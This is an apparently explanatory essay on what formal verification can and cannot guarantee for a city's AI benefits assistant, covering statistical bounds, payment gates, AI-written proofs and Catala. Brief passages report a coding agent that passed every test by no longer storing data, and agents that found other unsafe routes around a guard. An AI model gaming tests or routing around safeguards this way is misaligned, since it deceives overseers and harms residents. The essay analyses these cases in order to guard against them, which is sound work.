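A box can also contain sentences that don't belong there. When asked to reword "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", Vicuna-13b instead produced a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation. If the encoder placed that sentence in a proved box, the proof would guarantee the wrong classification. The researchers found a sentence from the other class in at most three of the 3,400 boxes for robot questions and in none of the medical boxes. But some labels were doubtful, and two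 people who judged a sample of the altered sentences often disagreed about which had kept their original label.

The city could sensibly put a classifier like this in front of its assistant and send a fixed reply, "You are talking to a computer program", whenever the classifier recognises the question. The proof would cover the classifier for questions whose vectors fall in the proved boxes, but not anything the language model writes.

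### Too many texts, and too large a model

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that can only submit texts to a model and read the results must, in the worst case, try every text to prove a property. A city that rents its language model over the internet is normally limited to such queries because it never receives the model's weights.

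A verifier with access to the weights can reason about many inputs at once. Ladner and Althoff analysed GPT-2 one layer at a time, but *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method that covers every step from the input vectors through all 12 layers to the model's choice of next token. The method tries to prove that this choice stays the same when the input vectors shift slightly. With shifts of up to 0.002 allowed, it certified 20 of 50 samples.

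Each of those certificates covers one token of one reply. A reply to a resident may run to 200 tokens, and each token depends on those before it. The permitted shifts also apply to vectors, so this method has the same problem of boxes that contain no real sentences. The certificates are also weaker than a proof, because the method estimates part of the error and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples, but some certificates were wrong. A factor of 2 eliminated the wrong certificates in the 450 test cases. This is good evidence that the factor is large enough, but it doesn't prove that it always will be.

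Agarwal and colleagues try to replace the language model with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads each token. Every move has a weight. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the results gives a number for the whole text, such as its probability. After decades of study, computer scientists have algorithms for comparing and simplifying weighted automata, but they lack such algorithms for transformers.

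The conversion starts from a transformer with a single attention layer. A program can compute attention's weighted average exactly by reading the tokens one at a time and keeping running totals. The next stage builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, up to a chosen length. Each entry is the model's output for the row's beginning followed by the column's ending. If a few rows are enough to reconstruct all the others, a small automaton can reproduce the table.

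With an alphabet of two letters and a maximum length of three, the table has 15 rows and 15 columns. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a maximum length of only two tokens, it would have about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns, or more than 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. The procedure as described is therefore a theoretical link between two kinds of machine, and is far from practical for checking a chatbot. Agarwal and colleagues also propose a test that samples a model's texts to judge whether an automaton is close enough to stand in for it. A passing result would hold with a stated level of confidence, so a property proved of the automaton would carry over to the model only approximately.

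A wider survey of the problem, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), reaches a similar assessment. Solvers still handle only small networks, and researchers have no adequate mathematical model of how changes in wording affect meaning. The paper predicts that verifiers will eventually prove individual properties of models with billions of parameters. That seems plausible given the recent pace of progress, but researchers would still need to define what counts as a small change in meaning.

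### The model may differ from one run to the next

A proof applies to one system S with fixed weights. A supplier that hosts a language model can replace it at any time, and customers often request the model by a general name that points to the current version. Changing the prompt, the standing instructions that the city gives the model, also changes the system that residents use. Even without these changes, a model can give different answers to the same message. Language models usually choose each token at random according to calculated probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often they choose less likely tokens, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely one.

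Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured how much these differences matter for a task that public bodies might well give to a language model. She had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, assign one of 21 policy topics to each of 1,200 questions that members of parliament asked the British prime minister between 1997 and 2008. She then compared its labels with those of human coders.

She ran the task in eight configurations in April 2026. The default gave the model a description of each topic, a rule for choosing between topics and six worked examples, with the temperature at zero. The others varied this in ways a reasonable team might, such as leaving out the examples, asking the model to reason before answering, or mentioning the historical period. Accuracy, meaning agreement with the human coders, ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

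A buyer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the choice of configuration hardly matters. But of the 1,199 questions with a label from every configuration, 291 (24.3%) did not receive the same label from all eight. The results divide as follows:

| Labels from the eight configurations | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All match the human coders | 717 | 59.8% |
| Some match and others don't | 215 | 17.9% |
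| All the same, but different from the human coders | 191 | 15.9% |
| None match, and they differ from each other | 76 | 6.3% |

The accuracy figures are close because each configuration gains about as many correct answers as it loses. But for a person whose case is among the 215, the result depends on a choice made by whoever set up the software. The 191 questions in the third row show why agreement is not a reliable test of correctness. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the default's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed.

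The human labels can also be disputed. One member of parliament asked about a refuge in financial crisis that served women facing violence from their partners. The human coders and five configurations classified the question as law and crime, while the other three classified it as social welfare. Both labels are defensible, so a specification that required one of them would be arbitrary.

In September 2026, Yorke ran the default five more times without changing anything. On average, any two of these runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels, and 65 of the 1,200 questions (5.42%) changed label at least once, even at temperature zero. If a model that extracted facts for the benefits assistant were equally unstable, two passes over a year's 100,000 applications would differ on about 2,780 of them.

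The changed configurations disagreed with the default on between 5.0% and 11.6% of labels, clearly more than the repeated runs did. Some of that gap may be due to a change in the model itself, because Yorke had requested it by its general name and the repeats came about five months after the main experiment. The experiment also covers only one task and one fairly old model, so other tasks and models may give different percentages.

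A natural safeguard is to send uncertain answers to a person. Yorke tried a rule that flagged any label whose extracted probability was below 0.99. Under the default, it flagged 36.0% of the labels, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, so the rule helped. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the same rule flagged only 0.9%, and accuracy among the rest was 68.7%, practically the same as without the rule. This may be partly because the software sometimes read the probability at a point before the final answer. A city could easily make the same mistake, and the rule as written would still look correct.

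### What a sample of tests can support

Without a proof, the city can fall back on a statistical bound, a limit on how often a failure occurs that it infers from a sample and holds with a stated confidence. Let p be the unknown share of cases in which the assistant fails. The chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If 3,000 tests produce no failure, the 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

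(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

When no test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests. The 95% confidence level means that if the city repeated the whole exercise many times, the limit would be too low in at most 5% of repetitions. A limit of 0.1% still allows about 100 failures in 100,000 applications. To bring that down to one, the city would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. A single failure among the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

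The calculation is simple, but its assumptions are demanding:

- **The tests are independent.** If the 3,000 messages are really 300 messages with ten rewordings each, failures will tend to come in groups. In the worst case the sample is worth only 300 tests, and the limit rises to about 1%, or 1,000 applications.
- **The tests resemble real use.** If 5,000 applicants write in Spanish and every test was in English, the assistant could fail all 5,000 without the tests giving any sign of it.
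- **The judge catches every failure.** If the judge notices only half of them, the true limit is about 0.2%.
- **The system stays the same.** A new model or prompt means starting the count again.

The bound is still useful because it applies to the whole assistant as it runs, which no current proof does, and shows how much failure remains possible. But it limits average failure over many cases, so it doesn't guarantee the outcome of any one resident's case.

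*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) combines sampling with a calculation that needs no confidence level. The method sets upper and lower limits on the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. The upper limit comes from sampling, much as above, but the formula allows for error in both directions and would give 0.12% for 3,000 tests with no harmful replies. When harmful replies are rare, sampling gives a lower limit of zero, which is true but uninformative.

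They improve the lower limit on the probability of a harmful reply. The possible replies to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token, and the model assigns a probability to each branch. Suppose a resident asks the assistant whether she is talking to a person, and any reply that claims to be human counts as harmful. If the model starts with "Yes" with probability 0.001, then continues with "I am a person" with probability 0.2, that branch has a probability of 0.0002. If a search finds another harmful branch with a probability of 0.0001, the chance of a harmful reply is at least 0.0003, or 0.03%. Searching further can only raise this figure. A random sample of 3,000 replies would miss a failure this rare about 41% of the time.

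The tree is too large to search completely, so the method looks for harmful branches by steering the model towards them. It compares the model's internal activity during harmful and harmless replies, and uses the difference to choose which branches to explore. Poor steering does not make the result wrong, because the method adds up the probabilities that the original, unsteered model assigns to the harmful branches it finds. Nazeri and colleagues report obtaining useful lower limits on the probability of a harmful reply for current large models.

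The guarantee covers only one prompt and replies up to a fixed length. It assumes that a judge's verdicts are correct and that a reply which has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows. The second assumption suits a leak of personal data or a false claim to be human, but it suits legal advice less well, because "You will lose your benefit" may become correct if the next words are "unless your sister keeps a separate household". A lower limit can refute a supplier's claim that something never happens, but it cannot show that a model is safe. To judge safety, the city has to rely on the upper limit and the assumptions behind the sample.

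### New York City's chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot on MyCity, its public services website, to answer business owners' questions. In March 2024 Colin Lecher of The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot's answers were encouraging business owners to break the law. The chatbot answered that landlords did not have to accept tenants who paid with housing vouchers, although the city forbids most landlords to discriminate by source of income. It also answered that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and that businesses could refuse cash, which the city has prohibited since 2020.

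The journalists found these errors by typing in ordinary questions and comparing the replies with the law. The chatbot once correctly answered a reporter's question about housing vouchers, but when ten staff members asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. Checking those ten replies for consistency would not have revealed the error. A few chosen questions cannot be used to estimate how often the chatbot was wrong overall, but they were enough to establish that business owners could not rely on it where a wrong answer might lead them to break the law.

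The city kept the chatbot online and warned users to check its answers. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down, calling it unusable and citing its cost.

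## Choosing which parts of a system to verify

The city cannot prove that its assistant will never give the kind of advice New York's chatbot gave. But much of the assistant is ordinary code, and some properties of that code limit the harm a wrong answer can do. A supplier will tend to offer the proofs that are easiest to produce, so the city needs its own way to decide which are worth the effort.

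### From a drawing to a list of candidates

The first step is to draw the system, with a box for each part and an arrow for each flow of data. A careful drawing usually brings in parts that a short description leaves out. Here these are the caseworkers' screen, a letter service, a payment service and a log. Written as a table, the drawing looks like this:

| Part | Receives | Passes on | Learned? |
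|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Residents' messages | Replies, and the facts of each case | Yes |
| Rules module | The facts of each case | Whether the applicant qualifies, and for how much | No |
| Risk model | The facts of each case | A ranking for review | Yes |
| Caseworkers' screen | Facts, eligibility results and ranking | Caseworkers' decisions | No |
| Letter service | Decisions | Letters to residents | No |
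| Payment service | Approved amounts | Transfers to residents' accounts | No |
| Log | Entries from the other parts | Records for appeals and audits | No |

The city then marks the learned components in the last column and follows the arrows from them. If the language model records the wrong income, the mistake reaches the rules module and then the payment service, even though neither is learned.

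The next step is to list the harms as things that happen to people. For example, an eligible family is refused, a payment goes to the wrong account, or a resident loses money by acting on wrong advice. Another resident appeals, and nobody can establish what the city decided or why.

For each harm, the city looks for a property of the ordinary code that prevents that harm whatever the learned component outputs. The proof about the income line did not establish such a property, because a recorded income of −1 broke its assumption. If the rules module instead rejected anything except a whole number of zero or more, and sent rejected cases to a caseworker, the proof would need no assumption about the language model and would cover every output the model could produce.

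### Putting a learned component behind verified code

Suppose the city wants to prevent payments to the wrong account. The language model can send requests to other parts of the system, such as "book an appointment" or "change the payment account". The city places a small program, called a gate, between the model and the rest of the system. The gate passes on the kinds of request on a permitted list and drops the rest.

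Let s stand for the payment records before a request, m for the text that the language model sends, and G(s, m) for the payment records after the gate has handled it. The property to prove is

G(s, m) = s, for every s and every m.

The language model appears in this statement only as m, which can be any text, so the verifier doesn't need the model's weights. It examines the gate, which might have a few hundred lines of code, and shows that no path through that code changes a payment record. The gate sorts every text the model could send into a handful of cases, and the proof has to deal only with those.

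Companies already use verified code for this kind of job. Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Cedar, a language for writing policies about who may do what to which records. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists Cloudflare and MongoDB among its other users. The city could write a policy that denies the assistant's account every action on payments. AWS verified Cedar using a specification in Lean, and it tests the production program, written in Rust, against that specification. Those tests matter because a proof about the specification applies to the production program only where the two agree.

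The language model can still affect payments indirectly, despite the gate. If it records an income of $1,200 as $2,100, the rules module will refuse an eligible resident without any payment request reaching the gate. The city therefore can't claim to have proved that the language model has no effect on payments. It can reduce this risk by also proving that the rules module uses only facts that the resident or a caseworker has confirmed on a form. This would show that someone pressed "confirm", but they may not have read the form.

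Blocking a harmful action also doesn't complete the resident's task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions. In one study of agents that handle transactions, a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. These percentages may not hold elsewhere, since they come from a single study and the review gives seven of its nine main findings the lowest rating for certainty.

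The study still suggests that the city should count completed tasks as well as blocked actions, and should prove that the payment service accepts requests only from the gate and from caseworkers' accounts. Even a perfect gate can't stop the model from sending requests that bypass it. The data-flow diagram helps because each arrow into the payment service is a route the proof has to cover.

### Five questions for each candidate

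A property that would prevent a harm is only a candidate. Before paying for a proof, the city can ask:

1. Can we state the property without settling a disputed value?
2. Is the part's behaviour fully defined?
3. Would a violation hurt someone?
4. Does the proof survive a model update?
5. Can an outsider check it?

A disputed value is one that reasonable people disagree about and that a supplier has no authority to settle. The council settled the income limit when it adopted the benefit rules, so a proof can take the limit as given. But there are several competing definitions of what it means for the risk model to treat groups fairly, and nobody has settled which one applies. A verifier might be able to prove that the model meets one of them, but somebody accountable has to choose it first.

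A part's behaviour is fully defined if its code determines what it does with every input, including a blank field or a date in the wrong format. The rules module can meet this standard, but a caseworker can't. For practical purposes, a rented language model can't either, because the city never sees its weights and the supplier may replace them.

Asking who would be hurt if a property failed helps exclude properties that are true but hardly matter. For example, a supplier could prove that no reply ever exceeds 2,000 characters, but that would benefit few residents.

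Models are updated often, so whether a proof is worth the effort depends on whether it has to be repeated after each update. A proof that the risk model is monotonic in income depends on that model's weights, so the supplier has to repeat it after every retraining. The supplier doesn't have to repeat a proof about the gate when the language model changes, because that proof covers every text that any language model could send. A proof can also be written to allow for policy changes. If it treats the income limit as a variable L instead of fixing it at $2,000, the council can raise the limit without invalidating the proof.

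An outsider who wants to check a proof needs the exact statement that was proved, the code, the proof and a program that checks it. She also needs a way to confirm that the city runs the same code. If the code has to stay secret, an auditor with access could make these checks for the public. For some properties, outsiders can check the result without trusting the software, much as a recount of paper ballots can confirm an election result.

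Here are the answers for six properties that a city might reasonably want:

| Candidate | No disputed value? | Behaviour defined? | Would a violation hurt? | Survives a model update? | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eligibility arithmetic follows the rules | Yes, once the council has adopted them | Yes | Yes, through wrong refusals and payments | Yes | Yes, with the code and proof |
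| No refusal goes out without a caseworker's approval | Yes | Yes, in the letter service | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the code and proof |
| The language model cannot alter payment records | Yes | Yes, in the gate and payment service | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the city also discloses who has access |
| The system logs every decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, when someone appeals | Yes | Yes, and residents can ask for their own entries |
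| All advice is correct | No, some advice is a matter of judgement | No | Yes | No | Only by testing samples |
| Fewer eligible families go without benefits | Partly; people may dispute who counts as going without | No | Yes | No | Yes, with population data, but not by checking a proof |

### Why the first four are good targets

The first four properties concern code that programmers wrote, and none depends on the language model being right. Each one still needs an exact statement, and writing it often exposes a problem.

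Consider the rule about refusals. A verifier can treat the letter service as a machine that changes state one action at a time. The property is that every refusal letter went out while a caseworker's approval of it was in force. The proof has three parts:

- At the start, the service has sent no refusals, so the property holds.
- Only the "send refusal" action adds a letter, and its code first checks that an approval is in force.
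- Only a request from a caseworker's account can put an approval in force.

Each action therefore preserves the property, so if it holds at the start, it holds after any number of actions in any order. Computer scientists call such a property an invariant. The language model may trigger many of the actions, possibly at inappropriate times, but the property will still hold.

Suppose a caseworker approves a refusal on Monday because the recorded income is $2,300. On Tuesday the resident sends a payslip showing $1,900, and the language model updates the record. On Wednesday the service sends Monday's refusal. The property holds because the approval was still in force, but the city wanted a caseworker to have approved the refusal on the current facts. If the city states that stronger property, a verifier can return these three steps as a counterexample, and the programmer can fix the fault by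 cancelling an approval whenever the facts change.

The environment model for this proof includes the assumption that only caseworkers use caseworkers' accounts. That assumption fails if someone else logs in with a stolen password. The proof also can't establish that a caseworker thought about the case before pressing "approve".

The difficulty with the log is the order of events. If the system sends a decision before writing the log entry, a power failure between the two steps leaves a decision with no record. Writing the entry first can instead leave an entry for a decision that never went out, which is easier to correct. A proof can establish that the code always writes the entry first, assuming the disk keeps all data it has confirmed as saved.

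The eligibility arithmetic is the most valuable of the four parts to verify because it affects all 100,000 applications a year. To prove it correct, somebody has to translate the benefit rules into logic so that a verifier can check the code against them. That translation takes substantial work and can introduce errors. The proof also doesn't cover the accuracy of the recorded facts, so a decision can still be wrong if the applicant's income was recorded incorrectly.

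### Why the last two are not

The city cannot verify that "all advice is correct" because nobody can write down what correct advice is for every message, and because any proof would no longer apply once the model or prompt changed. Sometimes it can verify a narrower property instead. For example, it could block any reply containing a dollar amount that the rules module did not compute for that case. Ordinary code can enforce this whatever the model writes, so a verifier can prove that the code blocks every reply it is specified to block. A reply could still tell a resident that she will lose $140 a month when she would gain it. An amount spelled out in words would also get through unless the programmers had accounted for it.

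The assistant is meant to reduce the number of eligible families who go without benefits, but this aim is left out of the verification because it isn't a property of the software. Some eligible families never apply, so the system has no record of them. A reduction also has to be measured against what would have happened without the assistant, which no analysis of its code can show. The city needs evidence about people to find out whether the assistant meets this aim.

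### AI has made proofs of ordinary code cheaper

Until recently, most of these proofs would have been too expensive for a city. The standard example is seL4, a verified kernel (the central program of an operating system). It has 8,700 lines of C, and its proofs take up around 165,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, or about 19 lines of proof for each line of code, according to Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London. These refinement proofs establish that the C code does only what a more abstract description of the kernel allows. The work took 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). When the developers later added one feature, re-verifying the kernel took about another person-year.

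*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* reports that other projects have typically needed three to ten lines of proof per line of code. If the city's rules module had 5,000 lines, it would need 15,000 to 50,000 lines of proof, written by specialists who are in short supply.

In December 2025, Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* that AI would change these economics. Language models make things up, but this does little damage in a proof because a small, trusted checker rejects every invalid step and the model tries again. Donaldson similarly argues that proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so nobody has to trust whoever found them. In his experience, the best models of late 2025 were the first to make a large difference.

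Results on a much larger scale followed in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code (the machine instructions a processor runs) of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from a Google project that tests widely used software by fuzzing, or running programs on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether they crash.

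The property was that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory a program should use, which attackers can often exploit. An assertion is a condition that programmers write into the code and expect always to hold. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover all inputs under 64 MB at 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes an input to a library. The proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not have established the same result.

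The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude's proofs run to about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a reserved block of memory) in the widely used library libexpat.

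The line counts, 180 million for Claude's proofs and 165,000 for seL4's, are a poor measure of how much was proved. Claude's proofs deal with individual machine instructions, which takes far more lines, and for most of the libraries the property proved is much weaker than seL4's. A library can exit normally and still return the wrong result. The income line with "less than 2,000" instead of "up to 2,000" would pass this kind of verification because it never crashes. OpenNET also reports one stronger result, a proof that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the format's published standard. A city that wants its eligibility arithmetic verified needs this stronger kind of proof.

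Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify part of Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that the agents, called AlphaProof Code, wrote over three million lines of Lean proof to verify Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts the count at about 6.5 million. The agents verified a test program that uses Signal's code for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's library. They proved that the compiled program has the security properties the DeepMind team specified. DeepMind has put the verification files on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so outsiders can examine both the properties and the proofs (Newzroom dot Africa, *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs*,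 2026).

All of this work can fairly be called "formally verified", but a buyer can't tell from the phrase alone whether a system does what its specification requires or just doesn't crash. Keles (2026), who is very optimistic about the technique, also complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people use the term to mean many different things and that systems described as formally verified can still have bugs.

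At least some expert teams can now produce proofs as fast as they develop software. Microsoft is rewriting its core cryptographic library, SymCrypt, in Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translates the engineers' code into the proof assistant Lean for verification. The Lean project quotes Son Ho of the SymCrypt team as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it" (Lean, 2026). A city's supplier may not have such experts, but Donaldson had never used Lean before AI helped him complete a sizeable proof in it. He also points to growing evidence that language models are good at repairing proofs after the code changes, which would matter to a benefits office because its rules change often.

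The savings apply mainly to code that people or AI systems write, such as the gate, the letter service and the rules module, and don't extend in the same way to the risk model. Donaldson is less sure that AI will fundamentally change the limits of fully automatic verification, because those limits come from the number of cases to cover, which even a clever language model can't reduce.

### The specification becomes the weak point

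A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement is the one the city needed. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) offers some evidence of where mistakes end up. One person directed a group of AI models that made 2,087 recorded changes to a body of verified work in 37 days. No incorrect proof got into the record. The errors were in the statements and the design, which is where that person focused.

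Weak specifications are particularly risky when an AI system writes both the code and the proof. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, yet passed every test. A specification can have the same kind of gap as those tests. For example, a rules module that refuses everyone satisfies the property that nobody with a recorded income above $2,000 qualifies. Similarly, a letter service that never sends anything satisfies the rule about refusals, and a system that makes no decisions satisfies the requirement to log every decision.

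The remedy is to pair each prohibition with a requirement that something happen, such as that everyone who meets the conditions qualifies and that every complete application reaches a caseworker's queue. Lorica describes a compression program, lean-zip, that avoids the problem because its central property is that compressing and then decompressing data returns exactly the original, for any data and any setting. A program that returned the data unchanged would also satisfy this property, so a separate test of how much space the program saves is still worthwhile.

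It is not yet safe to rely on a language model to write the specification. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models translated ordinary language into a formal language for planning problems, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. That is one benchmark in a narrow field, and newer models may do better, but a proof checker will not catch a well-formed specification that has the wrong meaning.

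Donaldson recommends reviewing specifications carefully and testing them. The city could do some of this itself. A caseworker who knows the benefit rules can read a plain-language version of each property and think of cases that ought to violate it. A programmer can write several deliberately wrong versions of the rules module, including one that refuses everyone, and check whether the verifier rejects them all. If a wrong version passes, the specification is missing something.

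### A correct server can deliver wrong answers

Developers can also verify the software that runs a language model. Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial and EPFL, a Swiss university, recently began a project called Keystone to do this, funded by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. They plan to use AI to build a verified inference server, the program that receives users' messages, runs the model on them and returns the replies.

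Such a server has an unusually clear specification. A transformer with weights w, given a text of tokens t₁ to tₙ, computes a function f(w, t₁, …, tₙ) that determines the next token. A simple program could compute f step by step, but too slowly for a busy service. Real servers therefore process many users' requests together, allocate memory in small blocks as needed, and store the results computed for an opening passage so that they can reuse them.

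The last of these shortcuts is useful for the benefits assistant because every conversation starts with the same prompt from the city. The server can process it once and reuse the result for each resident. But if a bug made the server reuse too much, one resident's reply might depend on another's messages. Donaldson lists such failures of isolation between customers among the main dangers, along with attacks that stop the service. The Keystone team wants to prove that the fast server refines f, meaning that its shortcuts never produce a result that f would not allow. The specification will have to deal with rounding, since processing requests in batches can change the order of additions.

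If the proof treats the weights w as a variable input to f, it will still hold after every model update, which is true of few proofs about language models. But it can't establish that the answers are good, because it would hold equally for a well-trained model, a badly trained one, or one with random weights. New York's chatbot would have given landlords the same wrong answer about housing vouchers even if it had run on a verified server.

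*AutoAssumption* (2026), a paper on discovering algorithms for machine-learning systems, makes the same distinction. A proof can show that an algorithm uses less memory, or that a program samples tokens from exactly the right distribution. The quality of a model's answers depends on statistics of its training data that nobody fully understands, so researchers can measure it with benchmarks but cannot prove it.

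Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises research on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. Keystone is one attempt to answer this wider question. Both concern the software around a model, not the quality of what the model writes.

Experts have also ranked verification against other security work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Formal verification of security properties came ninth in importance, while frameworks that control what AI agents are permitted to do came third. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell related products, and RAND asked its reviewers to check whether this influenced the recommendations. The two priorities overlap.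 The city's payment gate, for example, limits what an agent may do, and a proof can establish that the limit has no exceptions.

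## Turning law and policy into rules a computer can check

The council adopted its benefit rules in prose. Whoever translates them into logic for a verifier has to make choices, some of which will change who receives money.

### A general rule and its exceptions

Lawmakers usually state a general rule first and add the exceptions later, sometimes many pages later. Suppose the city's benefit rules include three articles:

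- **Article 1.** The monthly income limit is $2,000.
- **Article 12.** For a household with a disabled member, the limit is $2,600.
- **Article 30.** For a resident who shares a home with people outside her household, the limit is $1,700.

In most programming languages, a programmer would write a chain of tests: if the household has a disabled member, use $2,600; otherwise, if the resident shares a home, use $1,700; otherwise, use $2,000. A disabled resident who shares a home falls under both exceptions, and the articles leave open which one applies, but the code runs without error. With an income of $2,300, she qualifies only because the programmer happened to test for disability first.

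The programming language Catala is meant to prevent such accidents. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, built it on default logic, a kind of logic for rules that hold unless an exception applies. In a simplified version of their notation, the three articles become

⟨disabled : 2,600, shared : 1,700 | true : 2,000⟩.

The exceptions are to the left of the bar, each with its condition and its value. The general rule is to the right, and its condition here is "true" because Article 1 applies to everyone. If no exception applies, the result is the general rule's value. If exactly one applies, the result is that exception's value. If two or more apply, the program stops and reports a conflict.

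| Disabled member? | Shared home? | Income limit |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | $2,000 |
| Yes | No | $2,600 |
| No | Yes | $1,700 |
| Yes | Yes | Conflict |

The program can also report a gap in the rules. If Article 1 covered only households of one or two people, a family of three with a home of its own and no disabled member would have no limit.

The council should resolve the conflict in the last row. If it decides that disability takes priority, the programmer marks Article 12 as an exception to Article 30, and the result in the last row becomes $2,600.

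A lawyer and a programmer write a Catala program together, placing each piece of code directly below the paragraph of law it translates. Much of their work is making unstated assumptions explicit. Merigoux and colleagues tried this on Section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts part of the profit when people sell a home they owned and lived in for at least two of the previous five years. To code the two-year condition, they had to fix the length of a year at 365 days, as a regulation does, and state that the periods of owning and living in the home need not overlap. They covered about 15% of the section in four two-hour sessions.

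### What Catala has exposed, and where France uses it

Merigoux and colleagues also translated the whole computation of French family benefits, which draws on 27 articles of the social security code. In their test cases, the program gave the same results as the state's online simulator. The simulator had no option for children in the care of social services, so the researchers read its source code, part of the open project OpenFisca. They found that it omitted an exception to the income cap for families with one child in France's overseas territories. OpenFisca's developers then corrected the code.

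*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) describes this as a bug in the software that the family benefits fund uses for its payments, but Merigoux and colleagues report it only in the simulator's code. The difference matters to families because a wrong simulator may discourage them from applying, whereas wrong payment software sends them the wrong amount. The researchers found the error by comparing two programs and reading one of them closely, not by proving a theorem.

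*CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024), a later tool, automates part of the search with concolic execution, which combines concrete test runs with a solver. On the city's three articles, the tool might start with a resident who is not disabled and does not share a home. It runs the program, gets $2,000, and records the two conditions that led there. It then reverses one condition, uses the solver to find a resident who fits the new combination, and runs the program again. After four runs it has covered every path and found the conflict. Catala programs have no loops, so the number of paths is finite, though it may be very large.

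Goutagny and colleagues ran the tool on the Catala version of French housing benefits, which has 19,655 lines including the text of the law. The tool generated 186,390 test cases in less than seven hours of processor time. One conflict it found concerned people who share a bedroom with roommates. A lawyer still has to compare such a case with the law to see whether the mistake is in the law itself or in its translation into code. The tool checks for conflicts, gaps and crashes, so it would not detect that someone had typed $2,500 instead of $2,600 in Article 12.

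The French administration has tried Catala, but evidence of its use remains modest. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) mentions two proofs of concept, one with the family benefits fund and one with the tax directorate. According to *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, the tax directorate chose to move its working system to a different tool, Mlang. Mlang translates the directorate's existing code into modern languages, so it keeps past programmers' interpretations of the law. Those interpretations can be hard to recover. *Catala* (2022), an article in the bulletin of the French computing society, prints an expression from the old code and notes that only the person who wrote it could know which article of law it models.

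Merigoux and colleagues used the proof assistant F* to prove that the step translating Catala's exceptions into an ordinary programming language preserves their meaning. Their first version of the theorem was false, which they discovered only when they tried to write the machine-checked proof. The proof reduces the risk that the translation program garbles a rule, but it cannot show that the Catala code matches the written rule, so the city depends on people who read both to check that.

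A small user study suggests how hard that reading is. Eighteen law students with no programming experience received a short introduction and then some Catala code for Section 121, in which the researchers had reversed one comparison by swapping "at least" and "at most". After a question session, seven students answered that they could certify the code as doing exactly what the law requires, but only two of them had spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues find this very encouraging after a two-hour course, and the students were French and reading American tax law. Still, the other five were willing to certify a faulty program, so a city that planned to rely on a lawyer's signature would do well to give its lawyers worked cases to check along with the code.

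### Careful translations can disagree

Suppose the city asks two teams to translate the same benefit rules independently. If the results differ, at least one team has made a mistake, or the rules allow more than one reading. Vernie and Grabmair (2026) ran a version of this experiment in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, asking nine language models to formalise ten provisions of EU law on subjects such as data protection, consumer contracts and state aid. Each provision leads to a yes-or-no result, such as whether a contract term is unfair.

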